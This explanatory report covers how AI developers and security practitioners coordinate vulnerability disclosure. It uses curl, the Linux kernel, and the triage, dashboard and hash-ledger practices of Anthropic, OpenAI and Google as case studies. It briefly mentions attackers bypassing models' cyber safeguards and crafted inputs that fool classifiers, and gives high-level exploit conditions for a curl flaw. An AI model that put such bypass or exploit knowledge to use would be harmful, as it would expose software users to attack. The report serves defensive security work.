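# How AI developers and security practitioners coordinate on vulnerability disclosure and cyber safeguards

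## Who is involved and how vulnerability disclosure works

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling people about a security flaw in software, usually starting with those who can fix it and later including everyone who uses the software. For decades it mostly involved human researchers and software makers. AI developers such as Anthropic and Google have now joined on a large scale because their models find flaws in other people's code, contain flaws of their own, and can help attackers as well as defenders. They need working arrangements with security practitioners, who do security work professionally or as volunteers, for handling flaws and choosing cyber safeguards, which are limits on what a model will do in security work.

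CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier that lets people in different organisations know they are discussing the same flaw.

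In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder reports a vulnerability privately to the maintainer or vendor and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988, describes CVD as a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what they should do about the vulnerability and who else needs to know, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

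Two international standards codify the practice. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor handles a report internally. The usual practical handbook is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), written for CERT/CC. Its current web edition adapts ISO/IEC 30111 into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC stresses that the guide is not a standard and that many disclosure questions have no single right answer. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* gives volunteers advice on tasks such as setting up report intake and keeping an embargo list.

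### One bug, from report to installation

curl is a good project to follow, because its maintainers publish nearly everything. It is a free tool and code library for moving data over the internet, and its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that thirty billion installations exist. Some time before 7 October 2026 a reporter told the project about the flaw that became CVE-2026-92392. It was a use-after-free, meaning that the program went on using a piece of memory after giving it up; an attacker who controls what lands there next can sometimes steer the program. According to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026), a malicious server could trigger it during an upload over HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol. Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) gives the affected versions as 8.12.0 to 8.22.0.

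Under curl's disclosure policy, a serious report goes to HackerOne, a platform where only a handful of trusted people can read it. One of them confirms that a human has seen it. The security team then investigates and either accepts the report or explains why not. If the team accepts it, the team and the reporter work on the fix in a private branch of the code. They draft an advisory to tell users what the flaw does and which versions have it. They also need a CVE number, which curl can assign itself because it is a CVE Numbering Authority. The team warns the people who package curl for operating systems no more than seven days before the release, using a mailing list that doesn't allow longer embargoes. It merges the fix into the public code no more than 48 hours before the release, because anyone can read the fix once it is there.

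The curl team moved its release forward by a few weeks because of this flaw, which it rated "high", a rating it had given only twice since 2021. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced a week ahead that version 8.23.0 would come out on 14 October and withheld all details until then. CERT-FR, the French government's incident response team, relayed the news on release day in *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026).

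Whether the bug deserved its "high" rating is a matter of judgement. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (16 October 2026) that it could let an attacker run any code they chose on the victim's machine (full remote code execution), but only after "a long series of bad luck". He had expected half his readers to call the flaw overstated and half to call it underrated, but he got little response.

The patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users, can last far longer than the secrecy before the release. Stenberg (2026), in *[SECURITY ADVISORIES] curl 8.22.0* announced another flaw, CVE-2026-18924, on 2 September along with the version that fixed it. When the Linux distribution Debian already had a release candidate of the next curl version in its development branch, its *CVE-2026-18924* page still listed two older branches, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable.

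Sometimes the user cannot install the fix. In *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32* (2026), Stenberg describes meeting IT staff at a huge US power infrastructure company who wanted help upgrading an outdated copy of curl's library they had found on a Windows machine. He had to refuse because thousands of Windows applications use the library, many install their own copy, and only whoever built that particular copy can replace it safely.

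*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the curl project has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public since 26 October 2026 because its maintainers could no longer keep up with the reports. Private handling is now the exception, as more than 90% of submissions over the last few years fell below "high" severity.

### What each party wants and can withhold

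Hardly anyone in this process can compel anyone else, so it runs on what each party could refuse to supply.

Independent researchers generally want a fix and credit for it, and some want to be paid. They can withhold their reports. In *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator*, CERT/CC says it knows of no requirement that finders report to the affected vendor. It accepts that immediate publication can be a valid choice, though one likely to make vendors less cooperative next time. Bug bounty platforms carry reports, and often payments, between researchers and software makers. Their business depends on a supply of valid findings, and their leverage comes from the money. Stenberg wrote that in 2025 someone who had found a curl flaw could claim a bounty from the Internet Bug Bounty once the report was closed and public, with the amount depending on severity. Tying payment to severity gives reporters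 a reason to argue for a higher rating. curl still takes private reports through HackerOne but no longer offers any reward.

Open-source maintainers want reports they can act on and enough time for the rest of the project. They can withhold their labour, as curl's maintainers did in July 2026 when they accepted no vulnerability reports. They did so even though, according to Stenberg, the rules for numbering authorities require a response within 72 hours for some critical flaws. In *"ignore the slop"* (2026), Stenberg adds that no law requires an open-source project to fix anything, but he does not think curl could actually stop, because its reputation would suffer and some of its developers have contracts to supply secure releases.

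Commercial vendors have paid staff, customers to keep and a public image to protect. They can delay a fix or deny that the flaw is real, and some have threatened finders with legal action. When a vendor and a finder cannot agree, either may bring in an external coordinator such as CERT/CC. The disputes it handles are about whether the behaviour can be reproduced, whether it matters for security, how much to publish and when. Coordinators also help when one flaw affects many vendors. They aim to protect users, but they have limited capacity and choose which cases to take.

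Some government agencies, such as CERT-FR, warn the public about flaws, while others may prefer to keep a flaw secret for their own use. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris note that a government's decision to disclose depends partly on how likely another party is to find the same flaw and use it maliciously (paper abstract in Schneier (2017), *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*).

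AI developers have several of these roles at once. Anthropic is a finder and reporter when its Claude models find a flaw in someone else's code, and a vendor when an outsider finds one in Claude. It wants maintainers to act on its findings, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its models help defenders more than attackers. It can withhold its findings and also access to the model that produced them, which no earlier party had.

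### Publish, coordinate or keep quiet

The best-known argument for full disclosure, the immediate publication of all details, is economic. In his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier argued that a vulnerability harms a software company's users far more than it harms the company, so the company treats it as a public relations problem. He wrote that companies ignored flaws reported privately, dismissed flaws announced without details as "theoretical", and wrote patches only after researchers published the full details. Schneier accepted coordinated disclosure because he thought the threat of publication works almost as well as publication, but only as long as the threat is real.

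Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, had put the opposing view after a year of destructive computer worms. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, pointed out that every one of the worms exploited vulnerabilities for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that some used the same file names and code as those instructions. Vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, sometimes a year before, but few users had installed them. He argued that an administrator does not need to know how an exploit works to apply a patch. Culp wanted finders to tell the vendor, work with it on the patch, and then publish what the flaw affects and how to guard against it, but not how to exploit it. Most CVD policies now prescribe something close to this, although many finders do eventually publish technical details. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy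 vs. full disclosure*, saw Culp's essay as an attempt by Microsoft to restrict the flow of information.

Culp's evidence shows convincingly that attackers copied published exploit details. It gives weaker support to the idea that withholding those details would have protected anyone for long, since an attacker can also work out a flaw by studying the patch.

A third position is to say nothing, even to the vendor. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, gave the argument a simple model. Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher discloses it, attacks follow on machines whose owners have not yet patched; call their cost *A*. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, the cost is zero. If an attacker does find it, there is first a period of secret attacks, costing *B*, and then the public phase as before.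 With *p* as the probability of rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

*p* × (*A* + *B*) > *A*

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, rediscovery has to be more than 80% likely before disclosure pays. If they do equal damage, the threshold is 50%. Rescorla deliberately tilted the model towards disclosure by assuming that any second finder is an attacker. He still doubted that it paid. His data on past discoveries could not exclude the possibility that people go on finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate over long periods. In that case the supply of flaws is effectively endless, and the chance that a second finder hits on the same one in any given period is very low. His way of estimating *p* assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to turn up next.

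Critics challenged *p*. On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla conceded in the same thread that the question was open and had not received enough study. The following year, Andy Ozment of the University of Cambridge responded to the secrecy argument with data on rediscovery. The debate also depends on how vendors behave. Schneier's case depends on vendors responding to embarrassment, but Rescorla found no good empirical data showing that they do.

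### Three flows of information

Between AI developers and practitioners, information now moves along three routes.

When AI developers' models find flaws in other people's software, the developers report them to the software's maintainers and vendors. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic commits to having a human review reports, to labelling them as AI-discovered and to suggesting a fix where possible. The volume of reports sets this apart from older practice. On 5 November 2026, OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that curl's maintainers had asked to join, sent them a single automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities.

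Researchers also report flaws in AI products and models to the companies that make them. Anthropic handles these reports under a separate policy. Many of the flaws are ordinary software bugs, but some do not fit the traditional disclosure framework well. For example, CERT/CC once published a notice that attackers can use specially crafted inputs to fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. CERT/CC could not identify whom to notify, because the inventors of the method do not run the affected systems and outsiders often cannot tell which products use it.

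Practitioners also tell developers which legitimate tasks a model's cyber safeguards block and which safeguards attackers bypass. A wrongly refused request is not a vulnerability, so it gets no CVE number, and the disclosure standards were not designed to cover it. Developers have therefore had to create their own channels. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for instance, adjusts Claude's safeguards for security professionals, including open-source maintainers.

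### Two assumptions that AI has weakened

Most disclosure norms date from before AI could find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says they rest on two assumptions that no longer hold: that fixes move at human speed and that independent rediscovery of a bug is unlikely. Anthropic is therefore shortening its deadlines, as is Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team.

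Accounts of rediscovery mostly agree. Anthropic reports that the rate is rising but gives no figure. Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, says that several parties are now more likely to discover the same bug, and that her team finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year. Stenberg, who does not sell an AI model, thinks other people would have reported the 45 OSS Scanner findings if Anthropic had not. He also sees researchers immediately feed each newly published curl fix to their models to look for similar mistakes nearby.

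Some stages have sped up more than others. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers need no time to turn a patch into a working exploit. Models also help defenders write fixes, but Stenberg found that while some of OSS Scanner's proposed patches were almost exactly right, more often a person had to work out the fix. Models have also not taken over installing fixes, such as updating the stray library at the power company.

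In Rescorla's terms, *p* has gone up, which favours disclosure. If *p* were close to 1, disclosure would be the better choice whenever secret attacks did any damage. But faster exploitation of patches also increases *A*, the harm from going public while users are still unprotected, which raises the threshold for disclosure. The model cannot be used to determine how long a disclosure window should be, because it assumes that the fix and the announcement are released at the same time.

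## Checking what an AI model finds before reporting it

Before sending a report, which opens the disclosure window, an AI developer needs to check whether its model has found a real flaw. Otherwise the maintainer has to do it, often unpaid. The check requires skilled people, and models produce suspected flaws much faster than those people can review them. Anthropic's process is the best documented because the company publishes a count for each step.

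### From candidate to report

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) described how Anthropic searches open-source code for bugs. The company used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking skill. Each copy of the model ran in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, with the target program and its source code but no internet access. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to hold an interesting bug. Separate copies then took one file each, starting with the most likely. They read the code, guessed at a flaw and ran the program to test the guess. A copy that found something wrote a bug report with reproduction steps and a proof of concept, a small exploit that triggers the flaw. Another copy then judged whether the reported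 bug was "real and interesting", which removed trivial cases.

This search is cheap. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "candidates" as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. Anthropic has engaged six outside security research firms to do the triage. According to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), a firm reproduces the issue, decides whether the bug is real, rates its severity and writes the report for the maintainer. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its programme for securing widely used software with Mythos Preview, adds that someone checks for an existing fix before writing the report.

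How hard it is to confirm a bug depends on its type. Memory errors can be confirmed almost mechanically, because a tool called Address Sanitizer detects when a program touches memory it should not. Anthropic's researchers sent Firefox 112 bugs of this kind that they had found with an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and every one was real. A mistake in a program's permission rules may not crash anything, so the reviewer has to work out what the project meant to allow.

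Severity ratings matter because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings when it decides what to report. The November dashboard compares Claude's rating with the outside firm's for 1,868 findings. The two matched exactly in 88.0% of cases and were within one level in 97.9%. When they differed, Claude's rating was higher three times out of four. Agreement was much weaker for the 302 findings Claude rated critical. The firms agreed on 170 of them, or 56%.

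Even this comparison probably overstates how accurately the model rates severity. It covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and a finding that a firm downgraded is less likely to be among them. In May, Anthropic gave figures for a wider group, in which reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. That is 69% of the real findings, compared with 96% in the November table. Better ratings from newer models may explain some of the gap, but selection seems likely to explain a lot of it.

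Maintainers tend to give lower ratings still. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers an analysis by Echo, a software supply chain company, of 27 findings with CVE numbers. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after maintainers and independent scorers assessed them. In one case the model described an attacker taking control of other users' workflows in Temporal Server, a program for running long business processes. Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. It is hard to tell from source code how people deploy a program and whom they trust with its credentials.

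### Sending findings without an outside review

Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers. This saves time, and a maintainer who knows the code may judge a raw finding faster than an outside firm, but the maintainer also receives the false positives.

The conditions for using this route appear to have loosened. On the 22 May version of the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) labelled the 1,129 direct reports as sent to maintainers "at their request". The November label omits those words, and the accompanying text gives a maintainer's request as only one of the reasons for direct disclosure. Carlini and colleagues had promised in April that Anthropic would announce in advance any relaxation of human review. Anthropic's published list of changes between dashboard updates does not include this change.

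By 2 November, 63% of all reports had gone out directly, a route on which Anthropic itself warns of false positives. Anthropic still writes in its disclosure policy that each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human security researcher has confirmed. Its staff may look at some of the direct reports, but the dashboard gives no count of these checks, so "generally" may overstate how many findings have been confirmed.

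### Scope and review at OpenAI and Google

Developers also differ on which software they will examine. Anthropic's policy covers open-source software, and closed-source software only where the company has authorisation. In the April work, Carlini and colleagues studied closed-source programs offline and followed the rules of the relevant bug bounty programmes.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has a wider scope, covering open-source and commercial software and including flaws that OpenAI staff come across while using a product. It does not require the vendor's permission. That is sensible for accidental discoveries, because staff can't ask permission in advance, but the policy also covers deliberate scanning with AI agents.

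OpenAI's written rule on human review is the stricter one. Before the company sends out any report of a flaw that an automated system discovered, a security engineer must check that the report is accurate and reproducible. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer does the review. The policy has no exception for maintainers who prefer raw findings, although OpenAI reserves the right to deviate from any part of it. OpenAI also says it generally will not take part in bug bounty programmes.

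OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a large-scale programme in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits manually review every issue before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the evidence and compare the finding with the project's threat model, which describes the attacks the project is meant to resist. They then remove duplicates, reassess the severity and help write the patch. OpenAI says this review is needed because even its best models produce "a high volume of false positives".

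Google leaves more of the checking to its AI system, Big Sleep, a bug-finding agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero. Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra said that the agent found and reproduced each vulnerability without human intervention, and that a human expert was involved before reporting (Dataconomy, 2025). It is unclear from her statement whether the expert also reproduces the flaw or only reviews the report. Big Sleep's first real-world discovery was a memory error in the database engine SQLite. The team reported it in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release (Google Project Zero, 2024).

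Google's Project Zero also announced a trial of earlier public notice, which includes Big Sleep's reports (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google publishes the name of the vendor or open-source project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It withholds all technical details. The announcement does not make this conditional on the vendor's or project's consent.

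### What the dashboard counts

Readers can use Anthropic's dashboard to compare the flow through each stage on two dates 164 days apart. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the main May totals on a public security mailing list the day after Anthropic announced them, which provides an outside record of the starting point.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Net change per day |
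|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91.1 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27.3 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) | 26.1 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 8.5 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | 12.8 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21.3 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13.3 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |

The number of projects receiving reports rose from 281 to 680. On average, Anthropic added about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three of the reported flaws a day.

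These rates are approximate because the counting rules changed. The May figures covered bugs found by Mythos Preview. The November figures also cover other Claude models and include discoveries going back to November 2025, which raises the later totals. Anthropic also stopped counting many reported findings that duplicated one another and some that it had withdrawn, so its totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledgements were lower on 2 November than on 2 October. Maintainers could therefore have received more reports since May than the table implies.

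Anthropic calls human triage the "rate limiting step", which fits the gap between 91 new candidates and 27 reviews a day. But a second queue forms after review. The firms confirmed about 26 findings a day, while only 8.5 reviewed findings a day went to maintainers. By November, confirmed findings outnumbered reviewed reports by 4,147, up from 1,259 in May. Some of these findings need no report because the project already knew about the bug. Anthropic says it is holding back many others because of limited capacity. It also tries to match its reports to what maintainers can absorb, so hiring more reviewers would not by itself clear the second queue.

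Acknowledgement fell from 91% of reports to 71%. In Anthropic's usage, an acknowledgement means that a maintainer responded, not that the maintainer agreed.

### What the true positive rate leaves out

Outside firms reviewed some of the flaws Claude reported and judged 94.2% of those to be real. The figure doesn't cover findings the firms didn't review, or measure how many of the flaws are worth fixing.

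That share includes previously reported bugs and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because an attacker cannot normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic counts both because it depends on the firms for its figures and learns the maintainer's view only later. Firms can also misjudge a finding in either direction, and the dashboard includes a warning about this.

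In a hypothetical batch of 100 reviewed findings, the firms confirm 94, a true positive rate of 94%. If 15 of the confirmed findings are already known and another 20 fall outside the projects' threat models, maintainers have only 59 new flaws to fix.

The choice of which findings to review matters even more. Echo thinks the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample of the candidates, Help Net Security reported. Anthropic's account of its process supports this, since Carlini and colleagues wrote that they sent the highest-severity bugs to the human reviewers. A severe memory error with a working exploit is also the kind of finding that reviewers are most likely to confirm.

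By November the firms had not examined 31,590 of the 37,966 candidates. From the review results alone, the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the unexamined ones are real, to 99%, if all of them are. The true share is surely well inside that range, but applying 94.2% to all the candidates assumes that the firms reviewed a representative sample.

Stenberg, who maintains curl, received five claimed vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview. According to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, three were false positives, one was a bug with no security impact and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings in one heavily examined project cannot overturn a rate based on thousands of reviews, but they show that a maintainer may apply a tougher standard than the person who first checked the finding.

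### Patches are a harder test

A patch means that someone responsible for the code thought the problem was worth fixing. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable indicator of impact than the number of true positives. The number of patches is still an imperfect measure, since a maintainer may fix a harmless bug because the fix is easy, and a patch does not protect users who have not installed it.

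In June, Schneier noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and called the data "fishy". He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. In May, Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low patch count. Many reports were still early in their 90-day window. Some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for those patches and probably misses some. Maintainers were also already so overloaded that some asked the company to slow down.

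The first explanation has weakened with time. All 1,596 reports in the May total were at least 164 days old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no known patch. The real proportion is probably higher because some of the patches must be for later reports, though removing duplicates from the May total would lower it. Anthropic said in May that high- or critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include bugs that maintainers had fixed by then.

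Some of the unpatched reports will be false positives or bugs that maintainers have decided to leave alone, and these reports wasted maintainers' time. Others describe real flaws that no one has had time to fix, so users are still exposed. The dashboard does not separate the two groups.

Trail of Bits publishes a similar count for its work with OpenAI, listing 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases, with 466 fixes merged and 213 awaiting a decision. The merged share is 23%, compared with 12% on Anthropic's dashboard. The two programmes chose different projects and count different things, so these shares can't be used to rank the models. The higher share is consistent with maintainers merging more fixes when engineers supply a tested patch.

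### The ledger of hash commitments

Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but if Anthropic withholds them, outsiders have to take its word that the flaw exists. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem with a public ledger of hash commitments. A cryptographic hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called a digest. The same document always gives the same digest, and in practice nobody can recover the document from its digest or write another document with the same digest.

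Suppose Claude finds a flaw in an imaginary library called examplelib. Anthropic writes the details in a fixed format, which in shortened form might be:

`{"bug_class":"oob-write","project":"examplelib","title":"Overflow in parse_header"}`

Anthropic runs this text through the hash function SHA-3-512 and publishes the digest, 128 characters that look random, on 1 March. When the disclosure window closes in June, Anthropic publishes the text, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the March digest. If Anthropic had changed even one letter, the digests would not match.

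The real document is much longer and contains the technical description, the reproduction steps, the severity ratings and a hash of the proof of concept. The length also helps keep it secret. Someone who suspected a flaw in examplelib could guess a one-line document and test the guess, but would be very unlikely to guess several paragraphs exactly.

A match shows that Anthropic had this exact description by the time the digest became public. The company therefore cannot copy a flaw from somebody else's advisory and claim to have found it earlier, or quietly raise its original severity rating. The match does not show that the flaw is real, or when Anthropic told the maintainer, because the hashed document does not include the date of the report. The ledger's "date committed" is not independent evidence either, because Anthropic takes it from its internal records and says it can be earlier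 than the date it computed or first listed the hash.

Anthropic's ledger also hides which project is affected until the window closes. For Big Sleep, Google immediately makes public who received a report and when the deadline expires, so a missed deadline is easier to spot than with Anthropic's method. But Google does not commit itself to the report's contents, which makes a rewritten finding harder to spot.

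A ledger of this kind is useful only if its owner eventually reveals the entries. On 9 June, Garrity (2026), who works at the vulnerability intelligence company VulnCheck, reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that these disclosures had stalled. Garrity counted ten unpublished findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline and another 168 that would reach it within 30 days. The ledger had shown the same 27 fixed findings since its launch, although the dashboard gave a total of 88 advisories. The ledger also lacked CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE that Anthropic had named when it announced Project Glasswing.

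Anthropic did not update the ledger until late August, by which time those 168 findings had also passed the 90-day mark. In the new version, Garrity found 202 fixed findings, compared with 421 on the dashboard. Maintainers had fixed eighteen of the revealed flaws while the findings were still waiting in the queue to be reported. He also counted 245 withdrawn entries, more than the number of fixed ones, and took this as a reason to doubt the true positive rate. The count is weak evidence of false positives, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details, which creates a new hash, or when the bug turns out to be already known.

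The record has since improved. Anthropic published further updates on 2 October and 2 November, by which time the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries. CVE-2026-4747 is now on the public list. Anthropic keeps the hashes of withdrawn entries visible and has explained why its totals fell. However, many reported findings turned out to be duplicates, which suggests Garrity was right to suspect weak record-keeping.

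It is harder to say whether Anthropic has cleared the overdue findings. Everything it had reported by 22 May passed the 90-day mark by 20 August, though its policy allows extensions. Fewer than 100 of the 230 CVE records issued for its findings appeared on the November page. Anthropic says the rest belong to findings whose window is still open or to records that the issuing authority has not yet published. The headline counts omit the number of findings revealed or overdue. By Anthropic's description, an unrevealed entry shows when the company discovered the flaw and committed to the hash, but not when it sent the report, so an outsider cannot tell from the ledger exactly when that entry's deadline passes.

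## Sending reports at a pace maintainers can handle

After a developer checks a finding, a maintainer has to read the report, write a fix and release it, and in open source the maintainer is often a volunteer. In 2025 maintainers mostly complained that AI-assisted reports were wrong, but in 2026 their main complaint is that correct reports arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. Stricter filtering helps with the wrong reports, but it doesn't reduce the work of fixing real bugs.

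### What a usable report contains

The most useful part of a report is a small test that triggers the bug. Without one, a maintainer has to reconstruct the failure from a description before knowing whether it is real. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that minimal test cases let the browser's security team verify each bug quickly. According to Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, the Linux kernel's latest rules forbid sending a reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug) as an archive, a binary or a PDF. A reproducer too big for the message has to come as plain-text source code, with scripts that generate any large files. Plain text lets a maintainer check a stranger's code before running it.

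Models can now produce good reproducers. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from autumn 2026 that this used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two".

Models are worse at judging reachability, meaning whether an attacker can get to the faulty code in a real installation. Stenberg describes models that combine curl's many options in sequences no application is likely to use. Others find misbehaviour that happens every time, so any programmer who wrote such an application would notice it at once. A reporter who names one real program that uses the code in the dangerous way saves the maintainer from searching for one.

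The report should also explain what an attacker could gain from the flaw and under what conditions. CVE-2026-92392, the serious curl flaw, is a good example. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner and supplied a Docker image, a packaged environment in which anyone can rerun the attack. Stenberg called the report and the image "awesome". According to the curl team, an attack has several requirements, including an upload of roughly 135 KB to a malicious server, a specific sequence of memory allocations that differs between Linux distributions, and a payload that fits into about 23 bytes. The team therefore rated the flaw "high" rather than "critical".

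A candidate patch shows where the reporter thinks the fault lies, even if the maintainer rewrites it. Anthropic recommends that a patch-writing agent check at least that the original trigger no longer works and that the program still works correctly. It also tells maintainers to examine the patch as closely as any other outsider's. This review is warranted because in one of the 45 findings that OSS Scanner sent to curl, the model had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

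The value of labeling a report as AI-assisted depends on the project. The label gives curl's maintainers almost no information, since all of the hundreds of reports they received in recent months involved AI. In the Linux kernel, it determines how the bug is handled, because reporters must treat bugs found with AI help as public from the start.

Stenberg also asks for a short opening paragraph written by a human, which is probably the easiest improvement a reporter could make. AI-written reports run to hundreds of repetitive lines, even when the bug is simple.

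### curl: from junk to overload

In mid-2025 curl received about two security reports a week. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), around 20% were "AI slop", machine-generated text about problems that did not exist, and only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project's bug bounty had been a success until then, paying over $90,000 for 81 real flaws since 2019. But it also gave people a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced, and the maintainers closed it on 1 February 2026.

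Within months the junk reports had practically disappeared. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. Closing the bounty may have helped, but better models are probably the main reason. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, told him they saw the same trend, and not all of those projects had just closed a bounty. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, on which language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

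Better reports made maintainers' work harder. On one public holiday in May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it would have received in two months two years earlier (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*). By the end of the month, it was averaging more than one a day. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours.

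Two reports a week, of which 5% are genuine, yield roughly one real vulnerability every ten weeks. Seven a week at 15% yield about one every week. The number of reports has grown three or four times, but the number of real vulnerabilities has grown about ten times. Those take the most work because each needs a fix, an advisory and a CVE number, whereas a maintainer can simply close a junk report. About 43% of the 2026 reports described ordinary bugs, which also need fixing.

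In June, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, said he had apologised to curl's contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their proposed changes. The maintainers then took July off from vulnerability reports, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Within days his colleagues felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing features and improving the documentation. He knew of no resulting attacks, though he said it was too early to tell. A pause doesn't reduce the number of bugs, and he expected a queue of saved-up reports in August, with more duplicates than usual.

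According to Stenberg's count, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. That matches the total from the bounty's first six years and is far more than the 50 or so he predicted in April.

Besides handling lesser flaws in public, the maintainers have raised their threshold for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. They considered dismissing every low-severity report but decided against it because the CVE system has an appeals process, and someone else would assign a number to any real vulnerability they turned away. Instead, they now class more of the far-fetched cases as "just a bug".

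A HAProxy developer who commented on Stenberg's April post argued that an old, harmless bug can become exploitable when someone adds a new feature, so fixing it early avoids a rushed release later. curl's approach is compatible with that argument as long as the team fixes the bugs it downgrades. For those bugs, the team skips only the CVE and the advisory, which would create work for everyone who uses curl.

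### The Linux kernel sets conditions

The Linux kernel has far more developers than curl, but its security workload has also grown quickly. In August 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, published a chart of the CVE-numbered flaws fixed in each release. The Russian-language news report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) gives an average of about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 from version 7.0, and over 1,500 in version 7.2. Developers therefore have about three times as many security fixes to review and ship. Because they assign CVE numbers liberally as a precaution, the figures don't mean that Linux has become three times as dangerous. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed".

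The kernel's developers responded by rewriting their instructions for reporters. One problem was that two other documents also listed the security team's address. Willy Tarreau, who wrote the changes, thinks this may explain why many people sent reports there without reading the rules. The developers have removed both references.

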